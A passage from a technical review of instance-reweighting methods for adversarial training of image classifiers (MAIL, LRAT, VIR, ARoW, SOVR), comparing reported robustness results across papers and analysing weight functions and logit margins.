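Here β is the margin at which the weight equals one half (it is unrelated to the β in TRADES), and γ sets how steeply the weight falls around that point. The main experiments use $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}$. For each batch, MAIL does the following:

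1. Attack every image with ten steps of size 2/255, from a random start and within a budget of 8/255.
2. Compute PM from the network's probabilities on the attacked image.
3. Convert each PM to a weight with the sigmoid.
4. Divide the weights by their average in the batch, so that they average 1.
5. Multiply each image's loss by its weight and update the network.

The burn-in period lasts 74 epochs, until the first cut in the learning rate.

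MAIL comes in three forms. MAIL-AT weights the cross-entropy on the attacked image, as GAIRAT does. MAIL-TRADES uses the KL divergence for its attack and weights only the KL term, so the classification loss on each clean image keeps its full weight. MAIL-MART weights MART's classification loss on the attacked image and leaves MART's KL term unchanged.

### How steep the weights are

MAIL-AT uses γ = 10 and β = −0.5, while MAIL-TRADES and MAIL-MART use γ = 2 and β = 0. The values for MAIL-AT and MAIL-TRADES match the run commands in the public code from Qizhou Wang and colleagues. The weights before normalisation are as follows.

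| PM | MAIL-AT | MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.500 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.000045 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.12 |
| Largest weight ÷ smallest | about 3.2 million | 7.4 |

Suppose a batch contains four attacked images with margins of −0.8, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. MAIL-AT gives them 95.2%, 4.7%, 0.03% and 0.0001% of the total weight, while MAIL-TRADES gives them 43%, 31%, 18% and 7%.

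MAIL-AT therefore gives more weight to images that the network confidently misclassifies under attack than to those closest to the boundary. An image exactly on the boundary (PM = 0) gets less than a hundredth of the weight of a confidently misclassified one. Qizhou Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MAIL may be more sensitive to label errors than AT. A later method, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), instead gives the most extreme adversarial examples less weight, but it aims for probabilistic rather than worst-case robustness.

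The two main forms of MAIL differ both in how severe their weights are and in the loss they weight, so if one does better than the other, either difference could be responsible.

### Results over five runs

The next table gives the MAIL paper's results on CIFAR-10 as average test accuracy in per cent. PGD takes 100 steps, and APGD uses the cross-entropy loss.

| Network | Method | Clean | PGD | APGD | CW | AutoAttack |
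|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AT | 84.86 | 48.91 | 47.70 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| | MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 53.20 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| | TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.37 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| | MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.92 | 52.89 | 50.60 |
| WRN-32-10 | AT | 87.80 | 49.43 | 49.12 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
| | MAIL-AT | 84.83 | 58.86 | 55.82 | 51.26 | 47.10 |
| | TRADES | 86.36 | 54.88 | 55.02 | 56.18 | 53.40 |
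| | MAIL-TRADES | 84.00 | 57.40 | 56.96 | 56.20 | 53.90 |

MAIL-AT shows GAIRAT's pattern in a milder form. It beats AT by 6.3 and 9.4 points under PGD, but falls behind when the attack uses the CW loss. Under AutoAttack, it trails AT, which weights all examples equally, by 0.7 points on ResNet-18 and 1.4 on the wide network, though it beats GAIRAT by 11 and 7 points.

The reversal is larger on SVHN, where MAIL-AT scores 65.54% under PGD compared with 54.76% for AT, but 41.12% under AutoAttack compared with 46.58% for AT. On CIFAR-100, MAIL-AT scores lower than AT under both attacks, with 22.44% compared with 24.76% under AutoAttack.

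MAIL-TRADES does better. On ResNet-18, it beats TRADES by 2.5 points under AutoAttack and only 1.0 under PGD, so the gain is not specific to PGD. On the wide network, the AutoAttack lead shrinks to 0.5 points, about as much as results vary between runs, and the CW results are nearly equal. MAIL-TRADES gains 3.4 points on SVHN and loses 0.1 on CIFAR-100. Qizhou Wang and colleagues recommend it as the default.

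These gains come with a drop in clean accuracy of more than two points on CIFAR-10 and four on SVHN, so some of the extra robustness may come from the usual TRADES trade-off. Images with small margins tend to have large KL terms, so moving weight towards them strengthens the total penalty even though the weights still average 1, as raising the coefficient in ordinary TRADES would. The MAIL paper does not compare the two methods at equal clean accuracy, a comparison that would show how much the weights contribute.

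### What other groups measured

Two later papers retrained MAIL-AT on CIFAR-10 and found it much further behind AT. Each cell gives AT before the slash and MAIL-AT after it.

| Measured by | Network | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qizhou Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 48.91 / 55.25 | 51.61 / 48.88 | 44.90 / 44.22 |
| Kanai and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 52.5 / 55.0 | 50.0 / 42.1 | 48.0 / 39.6 |
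| Qizhou Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 49.43 / 58.86 | 53.38 / 51.26 | 48.46 / 47.10 |
| Liu and Chan | WRN-34-10 | 52.30 / 54.53 | – | 50.31 / 45.07 |
| Kanai and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 55.1 / 56.0 | 54.0 / 45.7 | 51.9 / 43.3 |

Kanai and colleagues measured an AutoAttack deficit of over eight points for MAIL-AT relative to AT on both networks. On the smaller one, the deficit was 8.4 points, up from 0.7 in the MAIL paper, because AT scored 3.1 points higher than in that paper and MAIL-AT scored 4.6 points lower.

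The AT baseline in the MAIL paper was probably weak. Fakorede and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with the same initial learning rate and weight decay, and cut the learning rate at the same epochs, but their AT network scored 47.92% under AutoAttack, three points more than the MAIL paper's. Their TRADES result, 48.32%, was almost the same as the MAIL paper's. MAIL-AT's 44.22% is 3.7 points below Fakorede and colleagues' AT result.

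The lower MAIL-AT score has several possible causes:

- **The bias.** Kanai and colleagues give β as +0.5, not −0.5. With that value, an image at PM = 0 would keep a weight of 0.99, and only confidently correct images would lose most of theirs. But they used the loss function from the original code, so the missing minus sign may be a misprint.
- **The burn-in period.** They describe one of 50 epochs for GAIRAT and mention none for MAIL. Without one, the margins of a barely trained network would have set the weights.
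- **The optimiser.** Their weight decay on the smaller network, which pulls the network's parameters towards zero, was a seventh of the original, and their initial learning rate was ten times as high. Both can affect the size of the logits, and therefore PM.
- **The checkpoint.** They chose it by PGD accuracy, with the same possible bias as for GAIRAT.

The papers don't contain enough information to separate these causes. On SVHN, though, the two groups' AutoAttack results for MAIL-AT nearly agree, at 41.2% and 41.12%. On CIFAR-100, Kanai and colleagues measured 16.7%, lower than the 19.8% they found for GAIRAT.

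Liu and Chan used yet another setting, with a slope of 30 and a bias of 0.07, although they call it the default. If they used the same formula, the weight falls from 0.89 at PM = 0 to nearly zero at 0.5. Their comparison puts MAIL at a disadvantage because they evaluated its final checkpoint but used a validation set to choose AT's, so robust overfitting could account for some of MAIL's 5.2-point deficit. They measured 51.97% for MAIL combined with TRADES and 52.19% for TRADES alone, so the small gain on the wide network did not reappear.

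MAIL-AT also has lower accuracy than AT under attacks that use only the network's outputs. On WRN-34-10, Fakorede and colleagues measured 58.34% for MAIL-AT and 60.12% for AT under Square Attack. Under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the outputs, they measured 59.24% and 61.05%. Kanai and colleagues found a wider gap under SPSA, with 53.0% for MAIL-AT and 60.8% for AT.

### Did a better distance measure cure the problem?

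Qizhou Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence by comparing weights based on κ with weights based on $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}$ in the same three training methods. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the unweighted results from their main comparison.

| Training method | Equal weights | Weights from κ | Weights from PM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 44.90 | 36.32 | 44.10 |
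| MART | 48.40 | 46.00 | 47.20 |
| TRADES | 48.10 | 44.40 | 50.60 |

PM beats κ every time, but the two measures were used with different weight functions. For MART and TRADES, MAIL's weights vary by a factor of at most 7.4, and GAIRAT's by 22,026 or more. MAIL's narrower range could explain those two gains even if PM is no better a measure than κ. The gain for AT is better evidence for PM, because MAIL-AT's weight function covers an even wider range than GAIRAT's. But PM only brings accuracy back to roughly the level of equal weights there, and the AT baseline is probably too low.

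Gentle weights alone do not guarantee an improvement. MAIL-MART uses the same gentle function as MAIL-TRADES but applies it to the classification loss on attacked images, and it loses 1.2 points where MAIL-TRADES gains 2.5. Leaving the classification loss unweighted, as MAIL-TRADES does, may matter more.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the complaint that κ takes too few values. They replaced the sigmoid in MAIL-TRADES with a step function with two weights, 0.8 for images at or below a threshold margin and 0.2 for those above it. AutoAttack accuracy was 50.30%, compared with 50.60% for the sigmoid, so a continuous weight was evidently not essential. A hinge function, which gives some images no weight, reached only 43.40%. However, its formula as printed removes the images with small margins, so the result does not show what happens when safe images lose all their weight.

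Using logit margins in place of probabilities lowered MAIL-TRADES to 49.20%. The drop may not mean that probabilities are the better measure, because logit margins have no upper limit and would produce much more unequal weights with the same slope.

Changing the training attack did not help MAIL-AT either. When Qizhou Wang and colleagues trained it on CW examples, its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 44.22% to 37.20%, and with the KL-based attack from TRADES it fell to 32.10%. MAIL-AT still depended on the training attack, even though probability margin was a better measure. However, each change of attack altered the training images as well as their margins, so the weighting may not explain the whole drop.

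An experiment by Liu and Chan tests whether margins that track distance more closely would help. They added a penalty that keeps the gradients of the logits small, so that a network cannot increase its margins just by scaling up its logits. Under AutoAttack, the penalty raised MAIL-AT from 45.07% to 46.25%, but it raised AT from 50.31% to 52.20%, so MAIL-AT's deficit grew from 5.2 to 6.0 points. The deficit should have shrunk if poor distance measurement were its main cause. With TRADES, the penalty moved MAIL from 0.2 points behind to 0.6 points ahead.

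A better measure thus seems to have recovered part of what GAIRAT lost, but weighting the cross-entropy on attacked images was still not worthwhile. Fakorede and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that both GAIRAT and MAIL-AT give the less vulnerable images too little influence on training.

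## LRAT and VIR, which keep a minimum weight on every example

Two later methods keep a minimum weight on every image, on the assumption that GAIRAT fails because it gives "safe" images too little weight. Locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), from Gao and colleagues, trains on two attacks and puts a lower limit on each image's total weight. Vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR), from Fakorede and colleagues, adds a constant to every weight. Both recover nearly all of the accuracy that GAIRAT loses under AutoAttack, but they gain almost nothing over equal weights when applied to ordinary adversarial training (AT). The minimum weight also seems to account for only a small part of the recovery.

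### How many images GAIRAT neglects

Gao and colleagues plotted the weights that GAIRAT gives to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and about four fifths were below 0.2. With the tanh function and λ = 0, an image gets such a weight only if it withstood at least six of the ten attack steps. If the other fifth all had weights near 1, the average weight would be about 0.2, and after normalisation each image in that fifth would count about five times as much as in ordinary training.

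The share of neglected images depends on the training attack. Gao and colleagues used steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget, so an attack that starts at the clean image needs all ten steps to use the full budget. With the steps of 0.007 in the original GAIRAT experiments, it needs only five. Images stay correctly classified for more of the smaller steps, which raises κ and lowers their weights. The original GAIRAT networks, trained with the larger steps, may therefore have neglected fewer images.

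### Does vulnerability depend on the attack?

Gao and colleagues argue that GAIRAT also gives low weights to the wrong images, because an image that is safe under one attack may be vulnerable to another. They measure vulnerability on the attacked image, using the true class's probability for PGD and the probabilistic margin (PM) for CW. Lower values mean greater vulnerability. On a GAIRAT network, the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW. Plots for an AT network showed a similar mismatch, so GAIRAT's weights did not cause it.

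Some of the disagreement may come from the use of two different measures. Suppose one attacked image has a probability of 0.35 for the true class and about 0.07 for each of the nine others. A second has 0.40 for the true class and 0.60 for a single rival. The first looks more vulnerable by true-class probability, and the second looks more vulnerable by PM (0.28 against −0.20). The rankings differ even if the same attack produced both images. Using one measure for both attacks would have isolated the effect of the attack.

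A training method that relies on a single attack can misjudge which images are safe, and LRAT tries to solve this problem.

### LRAT's objective

Training GAIRAT on CW did not cure its weakness to CW, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the weight function also had to suit the attack. LRAT attacks each image with both PGD and CW, and gives each attacked version its own weight. With $x'_{ij}$ for the version of image $x_i$ that attack $j$ produces, the loss for one image is

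$$\Big[C-\sum_{j}\omega_{ij}\Big]_+\mathrm{CE}(x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j}\omega_{ij}\,\mathrm{CE}(x'_{ij},y_i),\qquad \omega_{ij}=2\sqrt{1-V_{ij}} .$$

$V_{ij}$ is the vulnerability measure for that attack, and $[a]_+$ is the larger of $a$ and 0. If the two weights add up to less than the constant $C$, the difference becomes the weight on the clean image's loss. The total weight of an image is therefore never below $C$, which is 0.1 in the experiments.

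The next table gives the weights for four images, before normalisation. It assumes that both attacks end at the same probabilities.

| True class | Nearest rival | PGD weight | CW weight | Clean weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.90 | 2.61 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 0 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.10 |

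In the table, LRAT gives the first image ten times the total weight of the third, so it does reweight between images. Gao and colleagues call the method local reweighting and say it does no such global reweighting, but it is closer to a mild version of GAIRAT with a second attack.

The minimum also takes effect very rarely. As the formula is written, the clean image gets no weight even when the true class keeps 99% of the probability under both attacks. For the clean image to get any weight, the true class would need to keep about 99.95%, which few images are likely to reach on an adversarially trained network.

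LRAT's largest possible total weight is 48 times its smallest. The ratio is similar for GAIRAT with λ = 3, at 56 to 1, yet Kanai and colleagues measured only 37.7% accuracy for it under AutoAttack. The range alone therefore cannot explain why one method works better than the other. GAIRAT gives its smallest weight to any image that survives the attack steps, however narrowly, so many images can receive that weight.

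### What LRAT gains

Each cell in the table below gives accuracy without reweighting before the slash and with LRAT after it. The figures are medians over five runs, and the TRADES results are from epoch 60.

| Data and network | Base method | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AT | 51.16 / 53.01 | 49.74 / 50.49 | 48.57 / 48.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | AT | 53.13 / 55.01 | 52.26 / 53.72 | 46.21 / 46.13 |
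| SVHN, ResNet-18 | AT | 55.97 / 59.76 | 52.90 / 55.47 | 47.84 / 47.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 53.26 / 55.21 | 51.74 / 52.97 | 48.15 / 48.24 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | TRADES | 55.11 / 57.68 | 54.19 / 55.12 | 52.14 / 52.17 |

LRAT gains 1.9 to 3.8 points under PGD and 0.8 to 2.6 under CW, the two attacks it trains on. Under AutoAttack, no difference exceeds 0.2 points, and each is smaller than the standard deviation of LRAT's results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is minor and attribute this to attacks that LRAT did not train on. They recommend training on several attacks that search in different ways, but warn that adding weak attacks can reduce robustness.

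The gains under PGD and CW may not come from the weights either, because LRAT trains on two attacked versions of every image and AT trains on only one. Gao and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on both attacks with equal weights, which would show how much the second attack contributes.

Their ablation on ResNet-18 separates some of the other changes:

| Training attack | Weights | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
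|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Equal (AT) | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| PGD | GAIRAT's | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| PGD | LRAT's, no minimum | 52.66 | 49.20 | 47.72 |
| CW | LRAT's, no minimum | 50.57 | 51.13 | 47.81 |
| Both | LRAT's, no minimum | 53.52 | 50.71 | 47.80 |
| Both | LRAT's, minimum from clean image | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |
| Both | LRAT's, minimum from PGD version | 53.33 | 50.60 | 48.90 |

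With PGD as the only training attack, replacing GAIRAT's weights with LRAT's raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 15 points. Adding CW as a second attack raises it by less than 0.1 points. Most of the recovery therefore came from the milder weight function and didn't require the second attack or the minimum weight.

The minimum weight appears to add another 0.8 to 1.1 points, which is surprising if it takes effect as rarely as the formula implies. Normalising the weights before applying $C$ would make the minimum take effect more often, but Gao and colleagues don't specify the order. They say in an appendix that the clean-image term in the main runs included the loss on the PGD version, which the formula leaves out. The best variant, at 48.90%, beats AT by 0.33 points.

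### How VIR computes a weight

VIR starts from the observation that adversarial training treats classes unequally. Fakorede and colleagues cite a network trained without attacks that classified about 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly. After adversarial training, the same kind of network had about 17% accuracy on attacked cats and 59% on attacked ships. VIR gives more weight to images that the network finds hard even without an attack:

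$$\omega=\alpha e^{-\gamma p_y(x)}\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+\beta .$$

The first factor is large when the network assigns a low probability to the true class of the clean image. The second measures how much the attack changes the network's output. This second factor is held fixed when gradients are computed, so the optimiser does not reduce it through the weight. The constant β is the minimum weight.

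VIR-AT applies ω to the cross-entropy on the attacked image, with α = 7, γ = 10 and β = 0.007. VIR-TRADES applies it to the KL term of TRADES, with α = 8, γ = 3 and β = 1.6. Both use equal weights for the first 75 of 115 epochs.

As an example, a two-class classifier might give an image's true class a probability of 0.5 before the attack and 0.2 after it. For VIR-AT, the confidence term is $7e^{-5}=0.047$. The KL divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.2)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.8)=0.223$. Their product is 0.0105, and adding β gives a weight of 0.0175. The next table compares this image, in the second row, with three others.

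| True class, clean | True class, attacked | VIR-AT without β | VIR-AT | VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.217 | 0.224 | 2.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0105 | 0.0175 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.0007 | 0.0077 | 2.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.00003 | 0.0070 | 1.62 |

In VIR-AT, β lowers the ratio of the first image's weight to the last's from about 8,200 to 32. The weights of the third and fourth images differ by only a tenth, although the attack fools the network on the third image but not the fourth. VIR-AT thus gives almost equal weights to most images that the network classifies confidently, whether or not the attack succeeds, and much larger weights to images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. When Fakorede and colleagues added up the weights by class, cats had the largest total and cars the smallest.

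### VIR's results

Fakorede and colleagues tested VIR against PGD, CW, AutoAttack and FMN (fast minimum-norm), which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over four runs, with ResNet-18 before the slash and WRN-34-10 after it.

| Method | PGD, 100 steps | CW | FMN | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 51.58 / 54.45 | 51.75 / 55.17 | 48.92 / 54.05 | 47.92 / 51.90 |
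| GAIRAT | 54.91 / 57.09 | 40.95 / 44.96 | 38.62 / 44.50 | 32.89 / 42.29 |
| MAIL-AT | 55.25 / 58.86 | 48.88 / 51.26 | 46.83 / 51.64 | 44.22 / 47.10 |
| VIR-AT | 56.42 / 59.82 | 52.18 / 56.11 | 50.56 / 54.14 | 48.21 / 51.94 |
| TRADES | 52.07 / 54.81 | 52.26 / 56.02 | 49.74 / 53.95 | 48.32 / 53.09 |
| VIR-TRADES | 54.86 / 57.56 | 53.11 / 56.92 | 51.95 / 55.72 | 51.03 / 54.55 |

VIR-AT beats GAIRAT and MAIL-AT under all four attacks. Compared with AT, it gains about five points under PGD, but only 0.29 and 0.04 under AutoAttack, less than the variation between AT's runs. Under AutoAttack, it is within 0.03 points of AT on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and 0.36 points ahead on Tiny ImageNet.

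VIR-AT's largest gain over AT under AutoAttack came with a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images. VIR-AT scored 62.95% and AT 62.42%, with standard deviations of about 0.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in this case, the gain under PGD was more than three times as large.

### What the minimum weight does in VIR-AT

Three values of β on ResNet-18 show how much the minimum weight matters:

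| Weights | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 57.20 | 51.25 | 47.32 |
| β = 0.007 | 56.42 | 52.18 | 48.21 |
| β = 0.1 | 53.52 | 52.20 | 48.17 |
| Equal (AT) | 51.58 | 51.75 | 47.92 |

Adding the minimum improved AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising the minimum further made the weights more equal and removed most of the advantage under PGD, but did not change AutoAttack accuracy. A larger constant α makes the weights less equal. When Fakorede and colleagues raised α from 1 to 8, PGD accuracy rose from 54.38% to 56.68%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.25% to 48.02%.

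These results also cast doubt on the explanation that GAIRAT fails because it gives safe images too little weight. VIR-AT without β also gives them almost no weight, but it scores only 0.6 points below AT, while GAIRAT scores 15 points below.

One possible reason is that the update rule in the VIR paper, unlike those of GAIRAT and MAIL, does not divide the weights by their average. If the code doesn't either, the very small weights after epoch 75 would also make the updates much smaller. The network would then stay closer to the one that equal weights had produced, so neglecting safe images would do less damage. Smaller updates might also limit robust overfitting. Repeating the experiment with normalised weights would separate the effects of smaller updates from those of the weighting.

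The confidence term alone, also without a minimum, reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 45.48%. The KL term alone left it at 47.95%, almost exactly the same as AT. The result therefore depends on both the quantity measured and the minimum weight.

### VIR-TRADES and the size of the KL term

VIR-TRADES has a clearer advantage under AutoAttack. It beats TRADES by 2.7 points on ResNet-18 and 1.5 on the wide network, by 4.4 on SVHN, and by 1.4 to 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. But its weights also make the KL term larger for every image. Fakorede and colleagues multiply that term by 5 and by a weight of at least 1.6, so its coefficient is at least 8, compared with 4 on ResNet-18 and 6 on the wide network for their ordinary TRADES networks.

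A larger coefficient can increase robustness without reweighting, as it did in the original TRADES experiments, but the gain levels off. In *SOAR* (2020), raising the coefficient from 3 to 7 on a small ResNet increased accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.5 points. Raising it from 5 to 9 added only one point, and larger values added nothing more.

Fakorede and colleagues' sweep over α gives a rough estimate of what the weights contribute. At α = 1, the weights of the four example images lie between 1.60 and 1.66, so the method is close to ordinary TRADES with a coefficient of 8. It scored 50.08% under AutoAttack, already 1.8 points above their TRADES baseline. Increasing α to 8 raised the score by about another point, to 51.03%, and barely changed clean accuracy.

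That last point probably comes from the weighting. Raising β to 2.0, which increases the KL term for all images, reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 50.56%, so a larger coefficient would not have produced the same gain. However, half of the improvement appeared between α = 7 and α = 8, which is suspiciously abrupt, so the weights may contribute closer to half a point.

Gains of this size are hard to interpret when they come from one set of training choices. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) retrained TRADES on WRN-34-10, changing only the weight decay. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 53.08% to about 54%, which is most of the gap to VIR-TRADES, which reaches 54.55% on the same architecture.

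### A cleaner test of weighting the KL term

A method with no minimum weight provides better evidence that weighting can help. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2022) introduced anti-robust weighted regularization (ARoW), which multiplies the KL term of TRADES by $2(1-p_y(x'))$. An attacked image with a true-class probability of 0.2 gets a factor of 1.6, and one with 0.95 gets 0.1. The loss on the clean image keeps its full weight.

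On ResNet-18, ARoW and TRADES had nearly the same clean accuracy, 82.53% and 82.41%, but ARoW scored 51.33% under AutoAttack and TRADES 49.63%. With a smaller KL coefficient, ARoW matched the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher. A larger penalty for all images would normally reduce clean accuracy, so it does not explain this result.

ARoW also uses label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain labels, and the TRADES network in that comparison did not. When Yang and colleagues removed label smoothing from ARoW on the wide network, it still scored 55.01% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.31% for TRADES, and its clean accuracy was a point higher. Both networks used parameters averaged over many epochs. Without this averaging, ARoW scored 52.95% and TRADES 53.16%, but ARoW's clean accuracy was two points higher. ARoW's benefit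 may therefore be in clean accuracy, robustness or both, depending on the settings.

MAIL-TRADES supports the same conclusion, since it also weights only the KL term and can beat unweighted TRADES under AutoAttack. LRAT and VIR-AT mainly show that milder weights do less harm when applied to the cross-entropy on attacked images.

### Training harder on safe images

*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024), a follow-up to VIR, reverses the original idea by making training harder on safe images. It leaves the losses unweighted and varies the perturbation budget instead. One version multiplies the usual 8/255 by $e^{0.58\,\mathrm{PM}}$, where PM is the margin on the clean image. The budget ranges from about 4.5/255 for an image with a margin near −1 to about 14/255 for one with a margin near 1.

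This raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.95% to 49.96% on ResNet-18 and from 51.92% to 54.16% on WRN-34-10, much larger gains than LRAT or VIR-AT achieved. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point. But the new method trained with half the usual budget for its first 80 epochs, before the individual budgets took effect, so the gain over AT may partly come from that schedule.

Researchers still disagree about how much safe images, those far from the decision boundary, matter to robustness. *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, which is about a form of adversarial training that uses less compute, describes these images as less important and says that learning them leads to worse results.

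## Small logit margins and the one-vs-the-rest loss

Kanai and colleagues, who introduced SOVR, proposed that low weights on safe images may reduce robustness by keeping those images' logit margins small. They argue that weighting the cross-entropy barely enlarges the margins of hard images and shrinks those of easy ones, so small perturbations can change many more predictions. SOVR gives hard images a different loss instead of a larger weight. It beat ordinary adversarial training (AT) under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100.

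The measurements support the view that small margins are part of the reason GAIRAT and MAIL lose accuracy under stronger attacks. The mathematical argument for SOVR is weaker, and the margin explanation is hard to separate from a rival one based on entropy.

### One peak instead of two

Kanai and colleagues trained networks with several methods for 200 epochs, attacked every training image, and plotted the logit margins of the attacked images. With AT on CIFAR-10, the histogram had one peak near zero and another at large margins, which they attributed to hard and easy images respectively. With GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA (max-margin adversarial training, described below), the histogram had a single, sharper peak near zero. Compared with AT, these methods reduced the margins of the easy images and barely increased those of the hard ones.

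The number of peaks by itself is not a reliable sign of robustness. On SVHN, AT had two peaks at epoch 100 but only one at epoch 200. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the two peaks were close together, although TRADES was slightly more robust than AT.

The pattern would have been hard to see in a histogram of probabilities, because softmax maps all confident predictions close to 1, so logit margins of 5 and 10 look almost the same. This may make MAIL's probabilistic margin less useful for studying a trained network, though it ranks the wrong classes in the same order as the logits do.

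### When a margin guarantees robustness

A margin is large or small only in relation to how far an attack can move the logits. Suppose each logit $z_k$ has a Lipschitz constant $L_k$, which limits how fast it can change:

$$|z_k(x_1)-z_k(x_2)|\le L_k\,\|x_1-x_2\|_\infty .$$

Within a budget of ε, the true class's logit can fall by at most $L_y\epsilon$, and any other logit can rise by at most $L_{\max}\epsilon$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest of the constants. No attack within the budget can therefore change a correct prediction if

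$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}z_k(x)\;>\;(L_{\max}+L_y)\,\epsilon .$$

If both constants were 50 and the budget 8/255, a margin above 3.1 would be enough. An image with a margin of 7 would be safe, and one with a margin of 0.7 would have no guarantee.

Kanai and colleagues call an image without this guarantee "potentially misclassified". It may still be robust, because the bound assumes that the true class's logit falls and a rival class's logit rises as fast as possible at the same time.

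Lipschitz constants are very hard to compute for deep networks, so the test instead uses the size of each logit's gradient at the image, $\|\nabla_x z_k(x)\|_1$. This can never exceed the true constant, so every image the test flags is potentially misclassified, but the test misses images where the gradient is small at the image and larger nearby. The count is only a proxy, and doesn't prove that an attack can fool the network on the flagged images or that the others are safe.

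The proxy roughly matched the AutoAttack results. Networks with a high share of flagged test images had low accuracy. Most of the methods that favour hard images had higher shares than AT, while SOVR's share was lower. On CIFAR-100, AT and SOVR were close.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They used FAB, with no limit on the perturbation, to estimate each test image's distance to the decision boundary, then compared the ranking of images by distance with the ranking by logit margin. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 for a ResNet-18 trained with AT, 0.74 for TRADES and 0.68 for MART, but only 0.28 for an MMA network. For two images picked at random, the rankings agree on which is safer about 88% of the time for AT, but only 64% for MMA.

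In many networks, though not all, logit margins are a good guide to which images are vulnerable. This doesn't mean that margins can be compared between networks, and Ngnawé and colleagues did not include GAIRAT or MAIL in their study.

### How little a larger weight adds

To see why weighting might fail, Kanai and colleagues studied a much simpler problem with one image and $K$ logits, all starting at zero. The logits move in the direction that lowers the weighted cross-entropy, and no network connects them to pixels or to other images.

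By symmetry, all the wrong classes keep the same logit. If $m$ is the margin and $w$ the weight, the margin grows at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{wK}{K-1+e^{m}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad (K-1)\,m+e^{m}-1=Kwt .$$

The margin grows more slowly as the network's confidence increases, because the gradient shrinks. For large $t$, the margin is approximately $\log(Kwt)$, so multiplying the weight by ten adds only $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to the margin.

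The one-vs-the-rest loss, or OVR, slows down less. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathrm{OVR}(z,y)=\log(1+e^{-z_y})+\sum_{k\ne y}\log(1+e^{z_k}).$$

The loss is small only if the true class's logit is well above zero and every other logit is well below it. In the simple problem, the true logit rises and the wrong ones fall at the same speed, and

$$\frac m2+e^{m/2}-1=wt .$$

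The margin now approaches $2\log(wt)$. The ratio between the two margins tends to 2, regardless of the weights and the number of classes. The table gives both margins for ten classes at $t=1000$, an arbitrary point late in training.

| Weight | Margin, cross-entropy | Margin, OVR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.018 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.000045 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

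The last two weights are the unnormalised weights that GAIRAT gives an image with κ = 10 when λ = 3 and λ = 0, respectively. Large weights add little to the margins of hard images, but a weight close to zero almost stops an easy image's margin from growing.

A minimum weight limits this loss. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes a training method written by GPT-5.4 that uses the weight $0.35+0.65\max(1-p_y,\mathrm{sigmoid}(-m))$. The largest weight is less than three times the smallest, so in the simple problem the weighting would eventually change the margin by only about 1.

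### Where the simple problem falls short

In a real network, all images share the same parameters, so an image with almost no weight can still gain a margin from training on similar images. It can also lose its margin, unlike in the simple problem, where margins never shrink.

This matters for GAIRAT because the 50-epoch burn-in that Kanai and colleagues used gave easy images time to build up margins. With their λ of 3, the simple problem then predicts a smaller margin, but not one near zero. Something else must therefore have helped to reduce these margins, perhaps the network adjusting its shared parameters to fit the hard images.

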